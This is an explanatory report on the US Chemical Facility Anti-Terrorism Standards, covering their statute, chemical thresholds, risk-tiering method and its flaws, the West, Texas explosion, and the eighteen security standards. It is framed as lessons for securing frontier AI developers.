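# The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, their lapse in 2023, and what they suggest for securing frontier AI developers

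## What the chemical security program was and why it used performance standards

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were the rules under which the United States government regulated security at high-risk chemical facilities from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the program, in its last years through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rules contained eighteen standards, covering areas such as a facility's perimeter, deliveries, computer systems and staff vetting. Each standard set a result, and the facility chose how to reach it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined the program alongside the regimes for nuclear plants, the electric grid and payment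 cards, looking for lessons that might apply to companies building the most capable AI models.

### The threat, and why firms may spend too little on it

An attacker can exploit a chemical site in three ways. They can release a chemical on the spot, such as by blowing open a tank of toxic gas, and harm people who live downwind. They can steal a chemical, or obtain it by deception, and use it elsewhere. Or they can sabotage or contaminate it, for example by mixing it with a common material that it reacts with dangerously. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a fact sheet from June 2012, lists release, theft or diversion, and sabotage or contamination as the program's "security issues". It also lists the kinds of site involved, which include food and agriculture, mining, electronics, healthcare and universities as well as chemical manufacturers.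 A university laboratory may hold too little of any chemical to endanger its neighbors but still have one worth stealing.

Much of the harm from any of these attacks would fall on people other than the site's owner. Mitch and colleagues cite CISA figures showing that more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, and they argue that a firm in this position may have too little reason to invest as much as the danger warrants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a $1 million barrier lowers the chance of a successful attack by one in a thousand, and an attack would cost the firm $200 million and its neighbors $5 billion. The barrier is worth $200,000 to the firm and $5.2 million to the firm and its neighbors together. A firm that considers only its own losses will not build it, however well it understands the risk. Competition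 makes this worse, because a firm that builds the barrier takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

### Section 550

In 2006, federal agencies already regulated chemical plants, but mostly to prevent accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required plans for preventing accidental releases, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protected workers. The Coast Guard regulated security at certain waterfront sites. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) notice *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2006), which announced the coming rule, explained that the federal government had no authority over security at most other chemical facilities. DHS had worked with the industry on voluntary measures since 2003, offering grants and site visits, and many companies had also invested heavily themselves. But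 the Secretary of Homeland Security concluded that voluntary efforts would not be enough and asked Congress for the power to regulate.

By then, Congress had failed for five years to pass legislation on chemical plants. An article published by the Federal Bar Association (2008) attributes the eventual deal to the approaching congressional elections of 2006, because members feared criticism for having done nothing and control of the next Congress was uncertain. Congress and DHS settled on a page and a half of text, Section 550 of the department's appropriations bill for fiscal year 2007, which was the program's entire founding statute. The President signed the bill on October 4, 2006.

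Section 550 was a short provision that required DHS to issue "risk-based performance standards" for chemical facilities that, in the Secretary's discretion, presented "high levels of security risk". Those facilities had to assess their vulnerabilities and write and carry out site security plans, and DHS had to review every plan and inspect for compliance. DHS could fine a facility that violated an order and, if the failure continued, close it until it complied. Only the Secretary could enforce these provisions against an owner, so a neighbor, for example, could not sue under them.

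Congress also left "chemical facilities" and "high levels of security risk" undefined, and DHS drew its definitions partly from earlier bills that had never passed. Congress gave DHS six months to write the rule, whereas it had given EPA two years for the initial list of chemicals in its accident program and three years for a regulation. The authority was to end three years after enactment.

Congress was quite specific, on the other hand, about who stood outside the program. The Department of Homeland Security's *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*, which reproduces Section 550, gives these exemptions:

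- facilities regulated under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which include chemical and petroleum sites on the waterfront;
- public water systems;
- wastewater treatment works;
- facilities that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy owns or operates;
- facilities subject to regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The maritime and nuclear exemptions covered sites that already had security regulators. The water exemptions are harder to explain that way, and they stayed in the law even after DHS came to regard them as a critical gap.

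### The bar on requiring particular measures

The clause of Section 550 that most shaped the program barred the Secretary from disapproving a site security plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". The Secretary could disapprove a plan that failed to meet the performance standards. Another clause required DHS to let each facility choose its own "layered security measures", meaning several defenses that work in combination.

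If a facility's plan left a storage tank exposed to a truck bomb, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could reject the plan, because the standards required facilities to keep vehicles away from critical targets. But DHS could not order the facility to install concrete barriers. The facility could respond with barriers, a ditch, or a proposal to move the tank, and DHS would judge the new plan against the same standard. In its 2006 notice, DHS accepted that it also could not get around the clause indirectly, either by writing a standard so narrow that only one measure would satisfy it or by rejecting every alternative until the facility proposed the measure DHS wanted.

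DHS could still publish guidance describing measures that would probably be good enough. After it released a draft in October 2008, some commenters complained that terms such as "sufficient delay" were too vague. Others called the draft too prescriptive, citing its figures for the share of vehicles to inspect and the time allowed for removing a person's access. According to DHS's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards*, the department defined a few terms and removed every numerical benchmark that was not already in the regulations, because readers might mistake the numbers for requirements. This left facility managers without their clearest indication of how much security was enough.

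The same document shows the clause working as its supporters would have hoped. Six commenters feared that a passage about stopping armed intruders required armed guards. DHS replied that guards were one option. A facility could also detect an attack early and delay it until the police arrived, or install process controls that would quickly make the target harmless even if the attackers got through. A rule requiring guards would have given a firm no credit for process controls, which may well be the best protection of the three.

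Congress also declined to require what the industry calls inherently safer technology, such as switching to a less dangerous chemical or keeping less of it on site. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2019) notes that such proposals came up repeatedly but were never added to the statute. Critics doubted that the government could write useful requirements for so many different processes.

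### Four kinds of rule

Section 550 called for performance standards, which are easiest to understand by comparison with the alternatives. Chemical companies had already encountered all four of the following kinds of rule in federal safety law.

A prescriptive standard specifies the measures a regulated party must take. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, for example, specifies how licensees must store explosives. A performance standard, also called outcome-based, sets the required result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to toxic substances come close to this type: the employer must measure the exposure and reduce it when it exceeds the limit. Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. EPA's risk management program, for example, requires a facility to analyze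 a worst-case release, set up an accident prevention program and update its plan at least every five years. A disclosure duty requires a firm to publish or report information without setting a standard for its conduct. OSHA, for example, requires chemical manufacturers to label hazardous products and supply data sheets with them, so that workers downstream know what they are handling.

The main argument for performance standards is that the regulated sites differ so much. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that houses high-risk chemicals for research. A prescriptive rule might require a fence or wall around the site, which makes little sense on an open campus. Controlling who can enter the building would protect the chemicals better. Performance standards also let a firm choose the cheapest combination of measures that meets the standard, and adopt new measures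 without waiting for the regulator to change the rules.

Prescriptive rules also have defenders. A security manager whom the RAND team interviewed found the detailed federal rules for protecting classified information easier to understand and comply with because they left little room for doubt. Critics usually say such rules encourage people to tick boxes and assume they are secure. Flexible standards, however, let firms use their discretion to underinvest, so agency staff must read each plan and judge whether it is adequate. That judgment is partly subjective, and the work is hard to scale to thousands of plans. Small firms without security staff may also struggle to write a plan.

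DHS heard most of these arguments before it issued the rule. A majority of commenters favored performance standards, according to DHS's interim final rule, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007). Opponents warned that the standards were open to interpretation and might become arbitrary, that companies would fit their security to their budgets, and that such varied plans would be hard to compare. DHS answered in part that Section 550 required performance standards. It added that a standing executive order directed agencies to prefer them where feasible, and that the standards would still set a threshold every facility had to reach.

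The most damaging objection was that the standards contained no clear outcome anyone could measure. An inspector can check compliance with OSHA's exposure limits by sampling the air in a workshop, but no instrument can measure whether a facility meets a standard such as "deter cyber sabotage". Attacks on chemical plants are also so rare that a year without one proves little. One commenter proposed scoring every facility's vulnerability on a common scale, so that owners could see which measures reduced it most. DHS replied that the vulnerability assessment and the facility's risk ranking would give owners an indication of their level of risk. Owners could learn more from these about how dangerous a site was than about how much a given measure would help.

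In practice, CFATS combined performance standards with management-based regulation. Its standards were written as performance standards, but DHS could examine only a firm's assessment of its own risks, the plan it wrote and whether it followed that plan, as a regulator does under management-based regulation. Mitch and colleagues also class the program as a hybrid, but on the somewhat different ground that it selected facilities by risk and then held them to outcomes.

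### A facility's path, the timeline and the scale

Once a facility held any of 322 listed "chemicals of interest" at or above a set quantity, it had 60 days to complete the Top-Screen, an online questionnaire about those chemicals. DHS used the answers to decide whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, placed it provisionally in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. The facility then submitted a vulnerability assessment, which DHS used to assign a final tier, and a site security plan explaining how it would meet each standard that applied to it. If the plan looked adequate on paper, DHS issued a letter of authorization and sent inspectors; if the inspection went well, DHS issued a letter of approval. The facility then had to carry out the plan and audit itself every year, and by 2019 DHS was inspecting each covered site every two years. If a plan fell short, DHS explained why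 in writing and set a deadline for resubmitting it. DHS could enforce the rules with compliance orders, fines of up to $25,000 a day and, as a last resort, closure.

The legal history fits into a few dates:

- October 2006: Section 550 becomes law, with authority for three years.
- April 2007: DHS publishes the interim final rule, most of which takes effect on June 8. Congress later keeps the program going through annual spending bills, an arrangement that the chemical industry magazine C&EN described in 2014 as a source of problems for both DHS and the companies.
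- December 2014: the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act gives the program a statute of its own, still with an expiry date.
- July 2023: the authority expires, and CISA can no longer enforce the rules.

Most facilities that reported to DHS never had to write a plan. By December 2018 about 40,000 had submitted a Top-Screen. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS at that time classed 3,355 of them, or roughly 8 percent, as high-risk. About 5 percent of those, fewer than 200 sites nationwide, were in Tier 1.

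## Deciding which facilities are covered and ranking them by risk

DHS found high-risk chemical facilities mainly by asking facilities to report themselves. This spared DHS from surveying the whole country, but the approach relied on owners knowing that they had to report and submitting accurate figures. It also relied on DHS's formula for ranking the sites, which the department had to correct in 2011 and later replace.

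### The list and its thresholds

The chemicals are listed in Appendix A of the CFATS rules. DHS published a draft in April 2007, received about 4,300 comments and issued the final version that November. DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) sets a "screening threshold quantity" for each chemical, the amount that obliges a facility to report. A chemical that poses more than one threat can have a separate threshold for each. Sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas, has two because an attacker could release it from a storage tank or steal it in cylinders. Facilities had to report it if they held 5,000 pounds in total, or 500 pounds in containers suitable for transport.

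| Threat | Usual threshold | Stock that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a toxic chemical | 500 to 20,000 pounds, depending on the chemical | Total on site, with some exclusions |
| Release of a flammable chemical | 10,000 pounds | Total on site, with some exclusions |
| Detonation of an explosive on site | 5,000 pounds | Total on site, with some exclusions |
| Theft of a chemical weapon or its ingredients | 100 grams to 220 pounds | Stock in transportation packaging |
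| Theft of a poisonous gas | 15 to 500 pounds | Stock in transportation packaging |
| Theft of an explosive or its ingredients | 100 to 400 pounds | Stock in transportation packaging |
| Sabotage or contamination | Any shipment that must carry a hazard placard | Amounts the facility ships |

For toxic and flammable releases, DHS mostly adopted the threshold amounts that EPA already used in its accident program, but applied them to the total quantity on a site. EPA applies them to each process separately, on the assumption that the worst accident would empty the largest vessel, whereas DHS expected terrorists to attack several vessels at once. A plant with three separate processes, each holding 4,000 pounds of a flammable gas, would therefore fall below EPA's threshold of 10,000 pounds but exceed the same threshold under CFATS.

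The theft thresholds depend on how much an attacker would need. DHS set the usual threshold for explosives at 400 pounds because a small vehicle bomb requires roughly that much. For some ingredients of chemical weapons, it chose 2.2 pounds, far below the reporting thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's thresholds were meant to expose a government's weapons program, and a terrorist could do harm with much less.

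DHS also had to keep the number of reports manageable. The draft had set no minimum quantity for 105 of its 331 chemicals. Commenters pointed out that these included phosphorus, which is present in a glass of milk. Almost 4,000 of the comments concerned propane, for which DHS had proposed a threshold of 7,500 pounds. Campgrounds, bakeries and farmers who heated chicken houses with propane objected. DHS raised the threshold to 60,000 pounds, its estimate of the most that such customers typically use, and let facilities leave out tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. It dropped acetone and urea, two very common ingredients of homemade explosives, because bomb-makers would also need a less common chemical that stayed on the list.

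The chlorine threshold is harder to justify by risk alone. Under DHS's general rule for gases as toxic as chlorine, the theft threshold would have been 45 pounds. One commenter asked for 150 pounds, the size of a common cylinder, fearing that terrorists would use stolen chlorine against crowds. DHS acknowledged that attackers in Iraq had recently used chlorine cylinders, but it settled on 500 pounds. It argued that smaller amounts were unlikely to have significant consequences, and that a 45-pound threshold would burden many manufacturers and be difficult to enforce. A site with four 100-pound cylinders therefore did not have to report them under the theft threshold. The higher threshold seems to reflect chlorine's importance in industry more than any difference in toxicity.

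The quantity of a chemical is a crude guide to danger, as is the amount of computing used to train an AI model, but an owner can usually measure it without help. Universities, a partial exception, asked DHS to exempt them because they kept tiny amounts of many chemicals in many laboratories. DHS refused, partly because some of them had admitted that they had no complete inventory and no affordable way to compile one. It did exclude release chemicals used in laboratories under qualified supervision, but laboratories still had to count chemicals that someone might steal. DHS also let universities file by building or for the whole campus. If a university filed by building, each building might fall below a threshold that the campus exceeded, although DHS kept the power to decide what counted as one facility.

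### The duty to report

A facility had to submit a Top-Screen within 60 days of the final list's publication or of acquiring a threshold amount, whichever was later. DHS could also demand a Top-Screen in writing regardless of what a facility held, for example because of intelligence about terrorists' interest in a chemical. A facility that DHS had classed as high-risk had to file again within 60 days of any major change to its site or operations.

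Crossing a threshold gave DHS a reason to assess a facility but did not by itself make the facility high-risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines high-risk facilities as those where an attack could have serious consequences for human life or health, national security or critical economic assets. DHS could therefore set thresholds low enough to catch doubtful cases and dismiss most of them after reading the Top-Screen questionnaire. This burdened the many facilities that completed the questionnaire and were then found not to be high-risk.

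### An example: a farm-supply depot

Suppose a depot on the edge of a small town sells fertilizer and keeps 6,000 pounds of solid ammonium nitrate in bulk bags. It also has 12,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertilizer, with 8,000 pounds in a fixed tank and 4,000 in a trailer that a truck has dropped off.

Ammonium nitrate has two entries in Appendix A, according to CISA's flyer on the chemical. One covers a form that transport rules classify as an explosive, with thresholds of 400 pounds for theft and 5,000 pounds for detonation on site. The other covers ordinary solid fertilizer, which is listed only for theft, with a threshold of 2,000 pounds. A mixture counts if at least a third of it is ammonium nitrate. DHS chose the higher theft threshold for fertilizer to cover manufacturers and distributors but not individual farmers.

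The depot must therefore report its 6,000 pounds of bagged fertilizer as a theft risk. The same fertilizer loose in a bin would not count, because the theft thresholds cover only stock in transportation packaging. Anhydrous ammonia has a threshold of 10,000 pounds for toxic release. While the ammonia trailer is still attached to the truck that brought it, DHS treats its contents as in transit and counts only 8,000 pounds at the depot. Once the driver unhitches the trailer, the total rises to 12,000 pounds and the depot must report it.

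The owner could shrink the stock as follows.

| Stock on site | Ammonium nitrate fertilizer in bags (threshold 2,000 lb, theft) | Anhydrous ammonia (threshold 10,000 lb, toxic release) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 lb: report | 12,000 lb: report |
| After the trailer leaves | 6,000 lb: report | 8,000 lb: below threshold |
| After the owner sells most of the bags | 1,500 lb: below threshold | 8,000 lb: below threshold |

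The owner would still have to file the first report after selling the stock quickly, because CISA's flyer required one however briefly a facility held the chemical. If DHS had already classed the depot as high-risk, the owner could file a new Top-Screen showing the smaller stock, and DHS could then release the depot from the program. DHS had accepted from the start that a facility could reduce, replace or eliminate a listed chemical at any time. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, hundreds of facilities had made changes that took them out of the program or into a lower tier, although no law required them to use safer chemicals.

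This may have been one of the more useful effects of having thresholds, because removing a tank removes the risk that it will poison someone. But some of the danger may only have moved. A depot that keeps less ammonia on site may need more deliveries, and the program did not count chemicals on trucks. The ammonium nitrate would go to customers, and according to CISA's flyer, a reporting extension might apply to farms that spread it on their own land.

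### From a report to a tier

After receiving a preliminary tier, a facility completed a vulnerability assessment, in which it identified its critical assets and answered questions about how easily an attacker could get in, how its guards could respond and how it protected its computer systems. It then received a final tier, which determined how demanding its security had to be.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how DHS assigned the tiers. Its report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), describes three models, one for each main threat. For release, DHS assumed an attacker would let the chemical escape at the facility, and it estimated the risk to people nearby. For theft, it assumed the attacker would use the chemical wherever it would do the most harm, but did not specify where. For sabotage, it assumed the attacker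 would take the chemical away and mix it with water to produce a toxic gas, and it estimated the risk to a medium-sized American city.

The ammonia at the hypothetical depot would therefore count for more if a town were nearby, but the ammonium nitrate would count the same wherever the depot was.

By January 2013, DHS had classified about 4,400 of some 40,000 reporting facilities as high-risk. It had given 3,495 of them a final tier, with 117 in Tier 1, 406 in Tier 2, 1,040 in Tier 3 and 1,932 in Tier 4. About 90 percent of these facilities were in the program because someone might steal their chemicals, so most of DHS's ranking work concerned theft rather than the release of gas over a city.

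The first problems were in the release model. In February 2011, contracting officials responsible for running it told DHS managers that it contained incorrect data and had put some facilities in the wrong final tier. DHS adjusted the model that June and lowered the tier of about 250 facilities. About 100 of them then left the program, which means DHS had been regulating them as high-risk by mistake.

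In October 2012, DHS officials disclosed that the model had also left out population density for about 150 facilities in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, so it could not properly estimate how many people a release there would harm. By February 2013, officials expected the error to affect only about two facilities, both of which already had tiers because of other chemicals. Still, population is one of the most basic inputs to a model of toxic releases, and DHS had been assigning tiers for years before anyone noticed that it was missing for these facilities.

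### What the first method left out

The more serious criticism concerned the method itself. DHS told the public that a facility's risk depended on three things: the consequences of an attack, the likelihood that someone would attempt one (threat) and the likelihood that the attempt would succeed (vulnerability). The government's own plan for protecting infrastructure called for all three. A common way to combine them is to multiply:

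risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose a successful attack on either of two facilities would kill 1,000 people, and the chance of an attempt at each is 1 in 10,000 per year. Attackers would succeed half the time at the first facility and one time in ten at the second, which has better security. Expected deaths are 0.05 a year at the first and 0.01 at the second, so the first is five times as risky. A method based only on consequences would rank them as equal. GAO found that DHS used a method close to that for most of the program.

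DHS did not use vulnerability to assign facilities to risk tiers, so it treated every facility as equally easy to attack. Facilities had to answer questions about their defenses, but officials told GAO that they had decided not to use the answers for tiering because owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses and nobody had checked what they wrote. Officials said the questions were still worthwhile because they made owners think about their weaknesses before writing a security plan.

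There is a reasonable case for leaving vulnerability out of the tier, although GAO did not accept it. If better security moved a facility into a lower tier, the facility would face weaker requirements and might remove the security. Ranking sites by how much harm their chemicals could do avoids this problem, but it gave two facilities with the same chemicals the same priority even if only one was well guarded. This was a drawback because DHS had too few staff to deal with every facility quickly.

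DHS left threat out of the risk calculation for the roughly 90 percent of facilities that were in the program because of theft. Officials had no document explaining why, but they argued that nobody could predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical and that the extra analysis might cost more than it was worth. GAO replied that the sabotage model also involved an attack at an unknown place, yet DHS included threat in that model. The officials' argument also seems to overlook how likely someone is to try to steal a chemical from a particular site, which is a separate question from where they would use it. For the remaining 10 percent, DHS estimated threat largely from the facility's location, using figures that were five years old. DHS updated those figures every year for a grant program, but the officials running CFATS did not know that theirs were out of date.

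DHS's measure of consequences was also incomplete. It counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage, although the legal definition of high risk includes critical economic assets. A plant that was the only source of an important chemical could therefore rank low if few people lived nearby. DHS had said in 2007 that it would deal with economic importance later, and in 2012 it engaged Sandia National Laboratories, a federally funded research center, to work out how. The Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration, two other parts of DHS, were already using economic data in some of their risk assessments.

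GAO recommended that DHS include all the elements of risk in its method and then have independent experts test the revised method, and DHS agreed. DHS had already convened a panel of specialists to comment on the existing models, but the panel's task did not include formally checking whether the models calculated the right values.

### West, Texas, and the trouble with self-reporting

GAO published those findings on April 5, 2013. Twelve days later, shortly before 8 p.m., a fertilizer storage and distribution facility exploded in the town of West, Texas. According to *Kids in Danger Zones*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, the explosion killed 15 people, injured more than 200, and destroyed over 150 buildings. Three of the buildings were schools, which would have been full a few hours earlier.

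The facility held ammonium nitrate and, by most accounts, had never filed a Top-Screen. Without one, DHS had no data on the facility to put into its models, however good they were. In 2007, commenters had warned that farmers and small businesses would not comply because they would not know that an antiterrorism rule applied to them. DHS answered that publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, counts as legal notice to everyone it affects, and promised to continue its outreach. Publication may settle whether an owner is liable, but it does little to ensure that someone who runs a fertilizer business has heard of the rule.

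It is harder to say what a Top-Screen would have changed. DHS might have asked the owner for a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, or it might have decided the site was not high-risk. The ranking method was also poorly suited to this kind of disaster. Because Appendix A lists ordinary ammonium nitrate fertilizer only as a theft threat, DHS would have judged it by the damage a bomb made from it could do somewhere else, rather than by the damage an explosion on site could do to nearby homes and schools. When DHS set the 2,000-pound threshold in 2007, it argued that terrorists want to cause as many casualties as possible and are therefore less interested in rural areas. That may well be true of terrorists, but it is little reason to discount the threat from an angry neighbor or a vandal.

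On May 11, 2016, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that someone had set the fire at West intentionally, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). The bureau offered a $50,000 reward. If the ruling is right, West was partly a security failure as well as a failure of safe storage. But the ruling does not show that the person who set the fire meant to cause an explosion or knew one was possible.

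In 2015, GAO found that the Top-Screens facilities filed did not always give DHS accurate information. A facility with a toxic chemical had to report its "distance of concern", meaning how far a toxic cloud could travel and still cause serious injury or death after a short exposure. Owners calculated this distance with an online tool, following DHS's guidance. GAO redid the calculation for a representative sample from DHS's database and estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 facilities with a toxic release threat, or 44 percent, had reported the wrong distance.

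Some of those errors would have made a facility look more dangerous than it was, but the more worrying ones made it look safer. According to The Washington Times (2015), at least 1,200 facilities had reported too short a distance. Such an error could keep a facility from being classed as high-risk for a toxic release, and it could then go unnoticed because DHS did not verify the data of facilities outside that class. DHS had refused to use owners' descriptions of their own defenses because nobody had validated them, yet it had been relying on equally unchecked distances to decide which facilities to regulate.

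According to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015), GAO concluded more broadly that DHS lacked reasonable assurance that it had identified all of the country's highest-risk chemical facilities.

Congress created one of the largest gaps in coverage by exempting water and wastewater plants, so better reporting could not have closed it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 DHS estimate that the exemption left out 6,000 high-risk facilities, more than the whole program covered at the start of 2013.

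### The revised method

In 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, DHS replaced both its risk model and the website where facilities filed their Top-Screens. GAO reported in 2018 that DHS had revised how it scored threat, vulnerability and consequences, so that the scores better covered the full range of threats in the program. The new method addressed GAO's earlier recommendations and most of the findings of an expert review that DHS had commissioned. DHS had also begun checking the information that facilities reported about themselves.

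The new method changed the ranking substantially. The Congressional Research Service, using data DHS gave GAO, reports that 48 percent of facilities changed tier. Another 1,154 became high-risk for the first time, and 430 dropped out of the high-risk group. The newly high-risk facilities equal about a third of the high-risk group at the end of 2018.

Some of these changes may reflect more accurate reports or changes in what facilities held, and the published figures do not separate those from the effect of the new formula. Even so, the changes suggest that a facility's tier depended heavily on choices DHS made in its model. Such a choice could determine whether an owner had to write a security plan or had no duties beyond the Top-Screen. Nobody could test either ranking against real attacks, because there were too few. There is good reason to prefer the second ranking, because it took more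 of the relevant factors into account, outside experts had reviewed the approach, and DHS had started to check the input data. But these reasons do not show how many facilities it still misplaced.

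## The eighteen standards and what satisfied them at each tier

Once a facility had its final tier, it had to meet eighteen short standards. Number 7 reads, in full, "Deter insider sabotage." DHS explained what it expected at each tier in the much longer *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009), which CISA later took over along with the program.

| Purpose | What the facility had to do, with the number of each standard |
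|---|---|
| Keep intruders out and detect them | Secure and monitor the perimeter (1) and the restricted areas and likely targets inside it (2); deter, detect and delay an attack for long enough to respond (4); keep monitoring and warning systems working (10) |
| Control access | Screen people and vehicles as they enter the site and its restricted areas (3) |
| Prevent theft and sabotage | Secure the shipping, receipt and storage of hazardous materials (5); deter theft and diversion (6); deter sabotage by insiders (7) |
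| Secure computers | Deter cyber sabotage and prevent unauthorized access to critical systems (8) |
| Vet people | Run background checks on those with access to restricted areas or critical assets (12) |
| Respond | Write and practice an emergency plan (9); train staff (11); raise protection when the threat rises (13); deal with any specific threat or weakness that DHS identifies at the site (14) |
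| Report and keep records | Report significant incidents to DHS and the police (15); investigate and record incidents and suspicious activity (16); put named officials in charge of security (17); keep records (18) |

On its web page *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, CISA later sorted the standards under five objectives: detection, delay, response, cyber and security management. It also gave a reason for flexibility unrelated to cost, which is that an attacker faces a new problem at each site if every site protects itself in its own way. That may well hinder a group that plans to attack several plants. But a group that needs only one can look for the weakest, and variety does little to protect the people who live beside it.

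Every high-risk facility had to address all eighteen standards, but it could address some by showing that they did not apply. A site with no computers, for instance, needed no measures for standard 8. A facility also did not have to protect everything equally. DHS gave the example of a site with one building that posed a Tier 2 theft risk and twenty storage vessels that each posed a Tier 4 release risk. The building put the whole facility in Tier 2, but the vessels needed only Tier 4 protection.

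The right measures also depended on what an attacker might want. If DHS had classed the farm-supply depot from the previous section as high-risk for both of its chemicals, the owner would mainly have needed to keep vehicles and explosives away from the ammonia tank. For the bagged fertilizer, it would have mattered more to count the bags, lock them up and check that customers were who they claimed to be, since a thief could place a false order instead of breaking in.

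### The perimeter standard

Standard 1 requires a facility to "secure and monitor" its perimeter. The CISA guidance illustrates why with a diagram of two imaginary attacks. At a site without perimeter barriers or sensors, nobody notices the intruders until they break through the wall around their target, six minutes into the attack, and help arrives too late. At a site with them, an alarm goes off at the fence and the responders arrive in time. The defense works if:

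time the intruders still need after detection > time the responders need to arrive

Suppose intruders need eight minutes to get from the fence to a chlorine tank and the police need five minutes to arrive. If the alarm sounds at minute six, the police arrive three minutes too late. If a fence sensor detects the intruders at minute one, the police arrive with two minutes to spare. The facility could instead keep the late alarm and add an inner barrier that takes four minutes to break through. The intruders would then need six minutes after the alarm to reach the tank, so the police would arrive with one minute to spare. A rule requiring fence sensors would have prevented the facility from using the barrier instead, although it protects the tank almost as well.

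DHS described the expected result at each tier in words:

| Tier | Effect on attempts to get in | Chance that an intrusion goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thwart most of them | Extremely low |
| 2 | Thwart or delay most of them | Very low |
| 3 | Delay a significant portion | Low |
| 4 | Delay a portion | No level given, but the facility needs a system to monitor and report intrusions |

A Tier 1 facility should have "an extremely vigorous perimeter security and monitoring system", while a Tier 4 facility need only "delay a portion of attempted adversary penetrations".

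Two quite different plans might satisfy the standard at Tier 1. One plant could fence its whole boundary, keep a clear strip on both sides of the fence, and place posts or ditches wherever a vehicle could approach. It could cover the whole fence with sensors and cameras, have a guard watch the screens at all hours, and install backup power. Another plant, with thousands of acres and all its chlorine in one corner, could put strong defenses only around the tanks, such as a wall and earth banks far enough out that a truck bomb could not rupture a tank. It could use software to monitor the sensors and a written procedure for power cuts, which the guidance offers as alternatives to a dedicated person and backup power.

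If the farm-supply depot were in Tier 4, its owner could fence the yard and have someone patrol it, or enclose only the tank and the fertilizer shed and watch them with cameras. DHS suggested no minimum distance between vehicles and critical assets at this tier.

The four levels are less distinct than their wording suggests. DHS gave the same examples of a barrier for Tiers 1 and 2: a fence that meets industry standards, with a clear zone on either side. For Tiers 3 and 4, the example was the fence alone. An owner would struggle to tell from these examples how an "extremely vigorous" barrier differs from a "vigorous" one. DHS distinguished the tiers more clearly on monitoring, but the example for a lower-risk tier was sometimes more demanding. At Tier 3, a "reliable" monitoring system had to work in ambient light, while one of the examples for Tier 4 was a system that works in all lighting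 conditions.

DHS could probably have been more exact here by asking each facility to estimate how long an intruder would need to succeed after being detected and how long help would take to arrive, and to test both estimates in drills. The results would depend on the assumed attacker and would reveal little about the risk from an insider or a bomb outside the fence. But owners and inspectors could have debated a number instead of having to agree on what "sufficient" meant.

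### The cyber standard

Standard 8 covers chemical process control systems, important business systems and other sensitive computers. DHS described the same result for all four tiers, "a low risk of a successful attack on the facility's critical cyber systems". Only some of the individual targets, which DHS called metrics, differed between tiers.

| Subject | Example target at Tier 1 | Example target at Tier 4 |
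|---|---|---|
| Watching the network | In near real time, with immediate alerts and a daily review of the logs | A weekly review of the logs |
| Responding to incidents | A team available at all hours | A defined capability, with no hours given |
| Dividing duties | Three people separately handle IT management, administration and security | No one person handles all three |
| Training | Before a person gains access to critical systems | Within a reasonable period of gaining access |
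| Records of the network | An inventory of critical systems and diagrams of how they connect | An inventory of critical systems |
| Audits | "Regular" | "Periodic" |

DHS's draft was more specific about how often audits should happen, and commenters objected. The final wording doesn't say whether "regular" means more often than "periodic". DHS removed numerical benchmarks but kept some figures, including the three people and the daily and weekly reviews.

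Most of the targets were the same at every tier. They included giving people only the access their jobs require, changing default passwords, controlling outside connections and installing security updates. Tier 4 sites may have been asked to do nearly as much as the others partly because distance offers no protection against a remote attacker.

Again, facilities could reach the result in different ways. A plant that was high-risk because of a toxic gas would concentrate on the computers that ran its valves and pumps. It might separate them from the office network and install a safety instrumented system, which independently shuts a process down when conditions become dangerous. A distributor whose chemicals were worth stealing might spend more on its ordering system, to stop anyone from creating a false customer or redirecting a shipment.

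Even two plants with identical equipment could use different security measures. One might give every control-room operator a personal account to trace each action to a person. The other might let operators share an account and instead control who enters the room, because logging in and out during an emergency is dangerous. DHS accepted physical controls as a substitute both in such cases and for old control systems whose passwords the owner could not change.

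This flexibility extended to which systems the standard protected. DHS's examples of systems a facility might consider critical included a headquarters computer that manages orders for a listed chemical and a minor control system on the same network as an important one. According to DHS's summary of comments on the 2008 draft, one commenter wanted to limit critical systems to those that could cause a release or realistically contribute to a theft. Another pointed out that an unimportant system may become critical through its connections. DHS let the answer depend on the facility.

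Another commenter objected that if each facility defined where its own systems began and ended, nobody could determine whether it complied. DHS replied that it had left many terms undefined on purpose. The commenter had a good point, because a company that draws the boundary too narrowly can protect everything inside it well and still leave a route to the chemicals. To catch this, a reviewer would have to understand the company's network about as well as its own staff did.

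### Whether the examples became requirements

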